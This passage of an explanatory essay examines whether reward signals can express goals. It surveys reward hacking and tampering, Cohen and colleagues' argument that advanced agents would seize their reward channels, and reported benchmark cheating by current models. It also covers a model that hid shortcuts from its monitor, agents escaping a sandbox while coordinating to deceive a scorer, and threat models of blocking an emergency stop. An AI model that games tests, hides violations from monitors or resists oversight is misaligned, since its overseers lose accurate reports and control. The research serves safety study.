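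E_C[f] = Σ P_C(h) · f(h) = Σ P_D(h) · f(h) = E_D[f]

No reward computed from the robot's history can rank the clean kitchen above the covered lens. The proof holds for any f, so a larger neural network or a perfect memory wouldn't help.

An imperfect picture allows the average reward to differ somewhat between the two cases. Suppose an expert who saw the whole history, and began with even odds, could guess the case correctly 55% of the time at best. If the total reward always lies between 0 and 1, its average can then differ by at most 0.1 between the two cases. (In general, if the best guess is right with probability (1 + d)/2, the limit is d.) Any difference in the right direction ranks the cases correctly, but the robot might need a few hundred trials to notice one this small.

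If the robot puts up the picture itself, its history includes the actions it took to do so. A reward based only on the latest image still can't distinguish this from cleaning. A reward based on the whole history can, but the designer has to recognise every sequence of motor commands that ends with a picture over the lens.

### A designer with her own sensors

The owner can avoid the limit by walking into the kitchen to check the floor. She can then give a reward of 1 if it is clean and 0 if it isn't, even though the robot's camera shows the same image either way. This makes a clean kitchen an objective goal, like the earlier goal of not waking the baby.

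She doesn't have to look every evening. If she inspects at random on one evening in ten and gives a reward of 10 for a clean kitchen, a robot that always cleans still averages 1 per evening, and one that relies on the picture averages 0. The rewards vary more, so the robot learns more slowly. The method also works only if the robot can't predict her visits. Otherwise it could do well by cleaning only on those evenings.

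Her visit doesn't help if the goal concerns something she can't detect either, such as bacteria she has no test for, or if she "visits" by watching the same camera feed. In both cases the proof applies again, with her records in place of the robot's history. Extra sensors reduce the number of situations that look alike, but she can measure the goal only if no situations that still look alike to her differ in a way she cares about.

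### Scoring a model of the world

Another response is to stop scoring observations and score what the agent believes about the world. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that choose actions by their expected utility instead of by a received reward, and that weigh several candidate utility functions by how probable each is given the evidence. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the states of that model. In its simplest form, the score of a history is

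U(h) = Σ P(s | h) · u(s)

where P(s | h) is the probability the agent gives to the state s after the history h, and u(s) is how good that state is.

This works well when a robot considers covering its own camera. The robot's model predicts that the crumbs will still be there afterwards, so covering the lens scores close to 0. A reward based only on the image would score it the same as a thorough clean, because both produce the same image.

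The proof still applies, because U(h) is still a number computed from the history, only by a longer calculation. If someone else covered the lens with a picture of a clean kitchen before the robot started, the robot can only rely on its prior beliefs. If it believes that 2% of clean-looking kitchens are pictures, it scores a real clean kitchen and a picture of one the same, at 0.98.

The designer also has to identify what represents a clean floor in the model. Holtman describes a "white box" model that lists physical objects with their positions, so the designer could write a function that looks for crumbs in the list. But he warns that a learning system may produce an almost unreadable model, in which only the predicted sensor readings have a known meaning. A utility function for such a model can refer only to those readings, which brings back the problem with the paperclip counter. Even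 a readable list can be wrong, since some sensor inputs may lead the system to list objects in the wrong positions.

### Rewards that take an experiment to measure

Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies agents that care about things they don't directly perceive, like a donor who wants to save a life in a distant country. One can always replace the hidden reward with the agent's own estimate of it, as the formula for U(h) does. Kosoy shows that this leaves expected utility unchanged but hides how much the agent loses through ignorance.

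Suppose one of two switches lights a lamp in a sealed room, and the reward is 1 for every step at which the lamp is on. The agent never sees the lamp and thinks each switch equally likely to be the right one. Its estimated reward is 0.5 whichever it presses, so by that measure it can't do better. An agent that knew the wiring would get 1 at every step. No amount of experience will teach the first agent which switch works, because nothing it observes depends on the wiring.

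Kosoy excludes such cases by redefining a state. An *instrumental state* is a full set of predictions, giving the probability of every series of observations for every way the agent might act from now on. Two situations that agree on all these predictions are the same state and must have the same reward. If a state's predictions match those of a fair coin toss between two other states, its reward must be halfway between theirs. The reward must also be continuous, so predictions affect it less and less the further they reach into the future.

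The main theorem is that each reward of this kind has an experiment that measures it. The experiment is certain to end, and its average result equals the reward of the state in which it began. For example, if 70 of a kitchen's 100 tiles are clean, the robot could wipe one tile at random and record 1 if it was clean and 0 if it wasn't. A single result is a poor estimate, but the average is 0.7.

An agent may destroy the thing it is rewarded for by measuring it. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent that wants paperclips uses levers to bend scrap metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery move wildly and ruins the paperclips. The agent should open the shutter only as often as it needs to learn what the levers do, so most of the reward comes while it is not being measured. In another example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can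 see which metal each ball is made of, but it has to do an experiment to learn which metal is heavier.

Kosoy also gives a limit on how much an agent loses while it learns, provided that the experiments are short enough on average and no mistake is irreversible. The second condition excludes some ordinary goals. A bodyguard robot might do best to block a bullet, but if it receives only blank observations after it is destroyed, its reward from then on has to be the same whatever happens to its client.

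This theory closely fits the claim about measurable goals, at least when the agent does the measuring. It allows the goal of a clean kitchen if the robot can detect the picture by driving across the floor, and excludes any goal that depends on a difference no experiment could reveal. The earlier proof still holds, and the theory shows which goals that proof does not affect.

### Learning the labels from data

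Designers rarely have a formula for telling from a camera image whether something is clean. Li and colleagues instead learn the labelling function, which makes such judgements, from examples. They compare an agent without this function to someone who doesn't know what the nouns mean when their boss says "get the *dax*, then throw away the *blick*".

The agent starts with recordings in which each moment has labels for a few basic symbols, such as "red", "triangle" or "drawer open". It trains a neural network to predict the labels, and the network then serves as the labelling function for any new reward machine. This solves the dictionary problem on a small scale, because the agent learns a few symbols from the world and the rest are defined in terms of them.

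Li and colleagues compared this with a reward model that learned to predict the rewards for whole tasks. They gave that model an advantage by providing the test tasks in advance. The table shows the average total reward under the true labels.

| Task | Learned labels | Whole-task reward model | Best example in the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
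| Repeat that circuit as often as possible | 5.36 | 0 | 3 |
| Visit red, blue and green objects in order but avoid triangles | 1.00 | −0.14 | 1 |
| Lift a red box and hold it | 1,538 | 0 | 736 |
| Find a green box, in a drawer if necessary, and lift it | 0.61 | 0 | 1 |

The first three tasks take place on a grid and the others in a simulated robot's workspace. In the robot tasks, the policy trained on the whole-task model earned high rewards according to that model but almost none according to the true labels. Without extra rewards for progress, the agent with accurate learned labels also scored 0 on these tasks, because it almost never opened a drawer or picked up a box by chance.

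These are good results for grounding a small vocabulary, but the "true" labels came from a function that Li and colleagues had written by hand for the simulator. They had therefore already connected the symbols to the simulated world, and the network learned to copy that connection. In a real kitchen, people would have to supply the labels, and the network would learn any mistakes they made. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the symbols may be ambiguous.

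### When the concepts change

A utility function that refers to an agent's model can stop making sense when the model improves. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in 2011. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. Suppose the robot's first model has two states for a floor, clean (worth 1) and dirty (worth 0). It later learns a better model in which a floor can be bare, damp or dusty. The original goal doesn't determine what a damp floor is worth.

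De Blanc suggested looking for the translation between the two models that makes them behave as similarly as possible. If a damp floor behaves half the time like the old "clean" and half the time like the old "dirty", it gets a value of 0.5. This method gives an answer without asking the owner, but it may not be the answer she would give. She might dislike damp floors more than dusty ones because someone could slip, and we can't learn that from how well the two models match.

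John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that the difficulty begins with people, because they value variables in their own models of the world. They don't observe these variables directly, and the agent's model may have no counterpart for them. The owner might want her kitchen to be hygienic, while the robot's model contains only the numbers of various bacteria. She might also want the kitchen to have good energy, which may not correspond to anything in the world. More accurate sensors would help with the first wish but not the second.

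If a detector outside the robot supplies the reward signal, the number keeps its meaning even when the robot replaces its whole model. Kosoy's rewards share this advantage because they refer only to what the agent would observe, so they are defined in every model. But Kosoy notes that a designer may begin with a reward defined in one particular model, and she would still have to translate it. In either case, someone has to build an idea of "clean" into the detector or the experiment, and may later discover that the idea was wrong.

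### How accurate are present-day measurements?

Companies that train language models use several kinds of detector to measure whether an answer is good. The simplest is an answer checker, which compares the model's final answer on a maths problem with a stored answer. It is connected to the mathematics through whoever worked out the stored answer. It can reject a correct answer written in an unusual form, and it accepts a correct answer that the model reached by bad reasoning. A formal proof checker such as Lean avoids both problems because it checks every step. For the goal "prove this formal statement", the symbols are what the goal is about, so the checker doesn't need to be connected to anything beyond them. The formal statement may still fail to capture the theorem someone had in mind.

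A *preference model* is a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would choose. Its training labels depend on what the judges could see, so an answer that is right and one that merely looks right to them get the same label. In OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, Long Ouyang and colleagues found that their preference models predicted the choices of new judges about 70% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the judges who had supplied the training data agreed with one another, about 73%. Neither figure measures how often the preferred answer was true.

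With a *rubric grader*, a person writes a list of criteria and a language model checks the answer against it. The criteria are also text, so their connection to the world depends on what the grading model learned in training and on any tools it can use. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested a related ability by measuring how well language models find errors in economics papers that evaluate policies. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99% in the cases that contained a single error. The 99% figure does not account for false alarms, which the study measured using an older model.

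Researchers have examined software tests most closely. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model is given a bug description and the code, and it must write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't named in the description, so a fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

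OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, at least 16% of the benchmark, or about 82 of its 500 problems, is flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had called the error rate "relatively low" in an earlier review. Its page *SWE-bench Verified* gives its previous estimate as 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The tests also pass work that people would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the original projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what wrote them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, some for poor style and others because the fix broke other code or didn't work. That figure allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that their projects had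 adopted. METR adds that the models had one attempt each and no feedback, unlike most human programmers.

METR found much less wrongful rejection than OpenAI did. Maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 problems and found a valid fix for only one problem. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked for tests that would reject some correct solution, and the fixes such a test rejects may still be wrong. METR's sample, unlike OpenAI's, also wasn't limited to problems that models often fail.

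OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that incomplete work passes. Since the best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a test that only a wrong answer can pass. The original programmers had written an "is not one of" check that behaved like "is one of", and the benchmark copied their faulty test, so a model that follows the task instructions will fail.

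Errors like these don't necessarily ruin a reward. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve found SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepting 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejecting 24% of correct ones. (Datacurve makes a rival benchmark and used a language model as the judge.) If the errors strike at random, a model that truly solves a share q of the tasks has an average score of

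0.085 · (1 − q) + 0.76 · q = 0.085 + 0.675q

A model that solves 60% scores 0.49, and one that solves 80% scores about 0.63. Both scores are too low, but they rank the models correctly, which is all a reward has to do to express a task. The ranking is correct whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1.

The errors in these tests aren't random, however, because they favour models that have seen the published fixes. Suppose one model solves 80% of the tasks, but half its correct solutions fail because they don't use the function name that the tests require. Another solves only 60%, but it has seen the published fixes and always uses the required names. If no wrong solutions pass, the first model scores 0.4 and the second scores 0.6, so the reward ranks the weaker model higher. OpenAI found signs of this. Every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some problems or their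 fixes from memory, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

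## What goes wrong when an agent maximises the signal itself?

A measure that is accurate in most situations can still fail as a reward, because an agent that maximises the reward will favour whatever situations the measure gets wrong. Suppose the cleaning robot in the two-room flat learns to vacuum the hall, empty its dust back onto the floor, and repeat this forever. Its sensor works perfectly, and every reward follows the owner's rule, which gives 1 for vacuuming a dirty floor. But her rule rewards acts of cleaning, and she wanted clean floors. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

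*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the signal. For example, the robot might bend its dirt sensor so that the sensor reports a freshly cleaned floor at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, cleaning without tampering ranks last in total discounted reward.

| Plan | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean both rooms, then stop | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … | 1.81 |
| Vacuum the hall, tip out the dust, repeat | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 5.26 |
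| Bend the sensor, then do nothing | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 9 |

The owner can stop the hack by rewriting her rule. If she also subtracts 1 whenever the robot dirties a clean floor, the second plan's rewards become 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and its return is about 0.53. Rewriting the rule doesn't help with the bent sensor, because any rule that relies on the sensor now uses false information.

Some cases are hard to classify. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a house robot that gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot interferes with the signal, but it needn't know that it has a sensor. They also describe a real agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race, which is clearly reward hacking. They treat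 all such cases as one problem, in which the reward the agent observes differs from the true reward.

### Typing in a better reward function

Holtman considers an agent that can tamper with its own reward function. People are unlikely to get a reward function right on the first attempt, so he gives the agent a terminal where they can enter improved versions. They might first reward the agent for every smiling person, then find that it hands out drugs that make people smile, and enter a new function that doesn't count those smiles.

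In his example, the function in the terminal counts new paperclips, and the agent has two possible actions. It can make 10 paperclips, or it can use the terminal to enter a function that pays 10^10000 at every step, whatever happens. Over two steps, with a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are:

| First action | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | At most 10 | At most 19 |
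| Enter the new function | 0 | 10^10000 | 0.9 × 10^10000 |

An agent that expects the terminal's future contents to determine its future rewards will choose the second action. Discounting can't realistically prevent this, because the discount factor would have to be below about 10^−9999. Holtman adds that the agent would fight people for control of the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning.

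A cap on rewards makes the agent less reckless. Suppose no reward function can give more than 20 per step and the task never ends. Making 10 paperclips at every step is worth 100, and taking over the terminal in the first step is worth 180. If a failed attempt earns nothing, tampering is worthwhile only if it has more than a 56% chance of success. The agent would therefore avoid long shots but still tamper if it expected to succeed.

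Holtman's remedy has the agent plan in an imagined world where the present reward function scores every future step. Entering the new function then earns 0 at the first step, and the second step is worth the same after either action, so making paperclips is better by 10. In the imagined world, the agent also chooses its later actions without regard to what the terminal contains. Without this second change, an agent rewarded for paperclips would have a reason to lock its owners out, because a new function could later make it do other work. With both changes, it has no direct reason to tamper with the function or resist correction. It still accepts corrections because, in the real world, it makes a new plan at each step using whatever function the terminal then contains.

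Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call the general principle "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. This principle protects the reward function but not the information the function uses, such as the paperclip count that Holtman's earlier agent read from a memory register.

Indirect incentives also remain. Holtman shows this with an agent whose emergency stop button has no effect in its imagined world. The agent may work out that it would get more paperclips by threatening people until they help, and that threats work better if it blocks access to the button first. Blocking the button then helps it get paperclips, even though the button isn't part of the reward function. Holtman notes that this incentive disappears if the agent predicts that its overseers would always reach the button first. His design also stops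 the agent automatically when its expected utility exceeds a set limit, which might stop it before it starts such a promising plan. Neither safeguard is certain to work, and an agent might still damage its safety devices because its model of the world is wrong or because it is trying actions at random.

### The delusion box

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied tampering in its most general form. They imagined giving agents like AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser, a *delusion box* through which all their perceptions pass. At every step the agent chooses both an action and a program for the box, and the program can turn any perception into any other. A program that always outputs the highest reward gives the agent the greatest possible return, whatever happens in the environment.

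Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent. The reward maximiser uses the box to fake rewards. An agent whose goal is to see certain observations uses it to produce them, and an agent whose goal is to predict its observations correctly uses it to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge about the world does not use the box, because faked observations would teach it nothing.

Two of the three agents that delude themselves receive no external reward, so replacing the reward with a utility function doesn't remove the problem if that function still scores the agent's perceptions. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can alter the agent's code. Under reasonable conditions, the reward maximiser in that world behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because damage to its code is the only remaining threat to its reward.

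### Learning from a corrupted channel

Everitt and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, an agent cannot learn which rewards are false and ignore them. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a *corruption function* turns it into the reward the agent observes. They measure *regret*, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than the best policy would have.

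Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen. The observations fit both of these worlds:

| | True reward in the shower | True reward in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 0.6 |
| World B | 1 | 0.4 |

If the robot spends a share p of its time in the shower, its regret per step is 0.6p in world A and 0.6(1 − p) in world B. Whatever p is, at least one of these is 0.3 or more. The worst possible regret is 0.6.

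The general proof pairs every world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, but the corruption function makes the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so it can't do well in both. Everitt and colleagues conclude that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

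They don't find this surprising, since observed rewards needn't have any connection to true rewards if any corruption is possible. Their next theorem is more worrying because it holds in a much easier setting, where only a few states are corrupt, many states have high true rewards, and the agent can never get trapped. For example, an agent might explore ten rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then settle in the room that shows 1. But if that room and the room that shows 0.1 are both corrupt, their true rewards may be swapped. The agent then gets a true reward of 0.1 per step forever when it could have had 1.

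An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence of true rewards can do just as badly. It does not aim directly for a high signal, but it still comes to prefer one room because of the rewards it observed there, and the same swap can make that room the worst one.

Everitt and colleagues show that *decoupled feedback*, which tells the agent about the value of states other than the one it is in, can solve the problem. An ordinary agent learns the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, where the sensor is faulty. If its owner could tell it about the shower while it was in the hall, it could discover the error. The designer may also be able to guarantee accurate feedback in some *safe states*, such as the laboratory. Safe states alone aren't enough, because an ordinary agent in the laboratory learns only the laboratory's reward.

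The agent can learn every true reward if it gets feedback about each state from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that could be corrupt. For example, if at most one state could be corrupt, feedback from three states is enough because at least two of them must be right. Under either condition, the agent's average regret falls to 0 over time.

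This result assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it is learning about. A supervisor who mistakes a shiny floor for a clean one will do so wherever the robot is, so a majority vote will only confirm the mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

An agent can use *quantilisation*, which means picking at random from a set of options with high rewards rather than always taking the best. If 20 states show high rewards and one of them is corrupt, a random choice lands on the corrupt one only 5% of the time, while a maximiser may choose it every time. This works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and the agent gives up some true reward for the protection.

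### Would an advanced agent seize its reward channel?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently capable agent would tamper with its reward signal, and that the consequences could be catastrophic. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with two hypotheses. The *distant* hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the *near* hypothesis is that it is the number the camera sees. The two predict the same rewards until something comes between the camera and the box.

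The argument has six premises:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, so it will think of the near one.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly.
3. It isn't strongly biased against the near hypothesis from the start.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
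6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at a game, if winning is possible.

The first four premises give the agent a reason to experiment. It could hold a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The reward would then be 1, which agrees with the near hypothesis and contradicts the distant one. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation could refute the near hypothesis, since every observed reward came through the camera.

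Some invented numbers show how little suspicion the agent needs. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6 and the discount factor is 0.99, so that leaving the camera alone is worth 60. The test takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing at worst. If the near hypothesis is true, the agent can then get 1 at every later step, which is worth 99. If it is false, the later steps are worth 59.4. Testing is better if the agent gives the near hypothesis a probability p for which

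59.4 + 39.6p > 60

which is any p above about 1.5%.

The last two premises link the agent's motive to disaster. The fifth implies that the agent can find a way to control the camera, and the sixth that people who tried to stop it would lose. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter explain that the agent could always use more energy to secure its control of the camera further, and people need some of that energy to grow food. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the conclusion that such an agent would leave us without energy depends on two assumptions.

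The most fundamental objection is that an agent trained on rewards may not be trying to maximise them, which is a separate question about training. The other objections apply to agents that are trying to maximise reward.

The third premise is doubtful because nobody knows how a future agent would weigh the two hypotheses. Both make the same predictions throughout ordinary training, so the data can't distinguish them, and the agent's weighting depends on which one the learning method favours. In the example, an agent that assigned the near hypothesis a probability below 1.5% would never run the test. This is a gap in the argument, but it offers little reassurance to a designer who can't measure that probability.

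The fifth premise needs an agent with many possible actions. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* concedes that the premise fails for simple systems that can do only a few things, but suggests that internet access would give an advanced agent many more options. The sixth premise is weaker than it looks, because winning a contest depends on more than ability. A grandmaster who starts with only a king and a pawn can lose to a beginner, and people would start with control of the electricity supply. Whether the agent could win depends on how much of that control people have already handed over.

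The agent also might not seek unlimited energy. In the example, the largest possible return is 100, so once the agent's control is 99.9999% secure, perfect security would add at most 0.0001 to its expected return. An agent whose reward included even a tiny penalty for using energy would stop there. But the reward in Cohen and colleagues' example has no such penalty, and a strict maximiser would pursue any gain, however small. The objection therefore helps designers who want to avoid the disaster, but it doesn't refute the argument about the agent in the example.

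Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible solutions, including agents that plan only a short way ahead, agents that imitate people, quantilisation, risk aversion, and inferring rewards from human behaviour, though they have concerns about each. Planning only a short way ahead makes the test less attractive. If the agent counted only the next two rewards, it would earn at most 0 + 1 = 1 by using the paper, compared with 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 by leaving the camera alone.

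### How often do current models cheat?

Today's language models cheat on tasks, though they can't take over a power grid to protect their rewards. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks where it could see how the scoring worked. It cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a larger set of software tasks, where it generally couldn't see the scoring.

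METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. OpenAI had to approve METR's summary before publication, which makes the unflattering finding more credible.

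Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, published a comparison in December 2026. Its test of reward hacking has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports these rates:

| Model | Share of scenarios with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
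| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan also uses a broad definition that covers tampering with the scorer and overstepping limits. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

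Results for the same model vary a lot between tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of tempting tasks, although Gray Swan found the two models equal. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed programming task that wasn't designed as a trap. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they suggest that a low score may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test.

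### Penalties for what a monitor sees

Penalising cheating also requires a measure, and that measure can be wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of one such mistake. In one training run, a penalty meant for taking shortcuts also applied by accident to the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

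*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. The 61% refers to how often terms related to hacking appeared, while features of solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. If both figures describe the same shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't acknowledge rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did fell only from 89 to 80. The model still acknowledged most of its shortcuts, but it wrote much less about them. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

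Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive in general. An agent gets a reward for completing its mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the mission is worth 10, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time if it breaks the rule and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Being caught costs 20. If d is the chance of detection, breaking the rule is better when

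9 − 20d > 5

which means when d is below 20%. If the monitor catches 30% of violations at first, obeying the rule pays. But if training also makes the agent better at avoiding detection, and d falls to 10%, breaking the rule is worth 7 and obeying it only 5. More training has then made the agent less safe.

The designer could raise the penalty above 40, which would make obedience the higher-reward choice again at a detection rate of 10%. But no fixed penalty is enough if the agent can keep lowering the detection rate, and a huge penalty severely punishes an obedient agent when the monitor raises a false alarm. Baum applies the analysis to an incident in July 2026. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, while about 1,200 of them exchanged messages about how to deceive the benchmark's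 automatic scorer.

### Is the reward or the measure at fault?

Reward hacking occurs because the reward measures the wrong thing. A penalty for dirtying the floor fixes the dust trick, and a reward based on final position fixes the boat race. Both of these better rewards are still a number per step. Google's misapplied penalty had the same fault, because it measured what the model wrote about shortcuts instead of whether the model took them. Everitt and colleagues' theorems assume that a true reward exists, and rule out only learning it from a channel whose errors have no known limits.

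Tampering gives critics of reward a better case. Wyeth and Hutter cite Cohen and colleagues' argument that AIXI would seek power over its creators whatever rewards they gave it. They take this as a reason to move beyond rewards, and would prefer agents with a utility function that the user can specify. This is a fair criticism of reward as a *received* signal, because a goal that arrives through a channel gives the agent a reason to control the channel, but it doesn't apply to reward functions in general. Holtman's safer agent still maximises a reward function, but scores its plans with the function it already has. A built-in utility function is no safer if it scores only what the agent perceives, as the delusion box shows.

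Other formats have the same weakness, so it doesn't come from simplifying the target to a single number. A formula in temporal logic, for example, needs a labelling function to detect that the door is open, and an agent can make that function give a false result as easily as it can tamper with a dirt sensor.

These failures, however, narrow the claim that any measurable goal has a matching reward. The number of dirty floors vacuumed is an accurate measure of cleanliness for a robot that never empties its bag onto the floor, but it is useless for one that does. For a goal to count as measurable in the sense the claim needs, its measure has to stay accurate under every policy the agent might find, including those that interfere with measurement, so checking it against ordinary behaviour isn't enough. The result of a chess game meets this condition if the agent can only move its pieces, but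 a hidden set of software tests doesn't if the agent can read the test files.

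## Does an agent trained on a reward adopt it as its goal?

Even if a reward expresses a goal perfectly and reaches the agent without error, the agent may still learn to pursue something else. Training changes the agent's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its policy, and the reward controls the size and direction of each change.

### What a reward does to the parameters

Many training methods use a *policy gradient*. The agent acts, and the algorithm then adjusts the parameters θ to make that action more likely, in proportion to the reward:

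new θ = θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction to move each parameter to raise that probability. α sets the size of the update. In a task with several time steps, the return from the current time step onwards replaces r.

Suppose the cleaning robot chooses between vacuuming and driving away. It has two yes-or-no inputs, whether the floor is dirty and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and a weight for each, starting at 0. It adds up the weights of the inputs that are on to get a total x, then vacuums with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Every training round is one decision in a dirty kitchen. The first time the robot vacuums, it earns a reward of 1. With α at 1, this raises both weights by 0.5, and the probability of vacuuming rises from 50% to 73%. Driving away earns 0 and leaves the weights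 unchanged.

Both inputs are always on in training, so the two weights rise together. When each reaches 2, the robot vacuums a dirty kitchen 98% of the time. It would also vacuum a dirty hall or a clean kitchen 88% of the time, because dirt and kitchens always appeared together in training.

The finished robot can't seek reward, because nothing in its policy represents reward. But if it had had a third input that came on whenever it expected a reward for vacuuming, training would have raised that input's weight as fast as the other two. The result of training therefore depends on what the agent already represents and which of those things coincide with reward.

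### Turner's argument

In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against the assumption that a capable agent trained by reinforcement learning would seek reward more or less by definition. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for binning rubbish, the robot is probably representing rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to bin rubbish. When the robot later discovers the button, it has no trained tendency to press it. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about buttons, and it would then bin less rubbish.

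Turner argued that an agent trained on a reward need not aim at reward, even though training keeps the policies that earn the most of it. He compared this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things, such as food and friends. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. He also dismissed the theorems that guarantee convergence on the best policy, because they assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

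The cleaning robot with two inputs shows that Turner was right about the definition. He also claimed that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals at all. That is harder to accept, because a designer can use a reward function to rank policies, as Bowling and colleagues do, whatever effect the function has in training.

### Agents that do track reward

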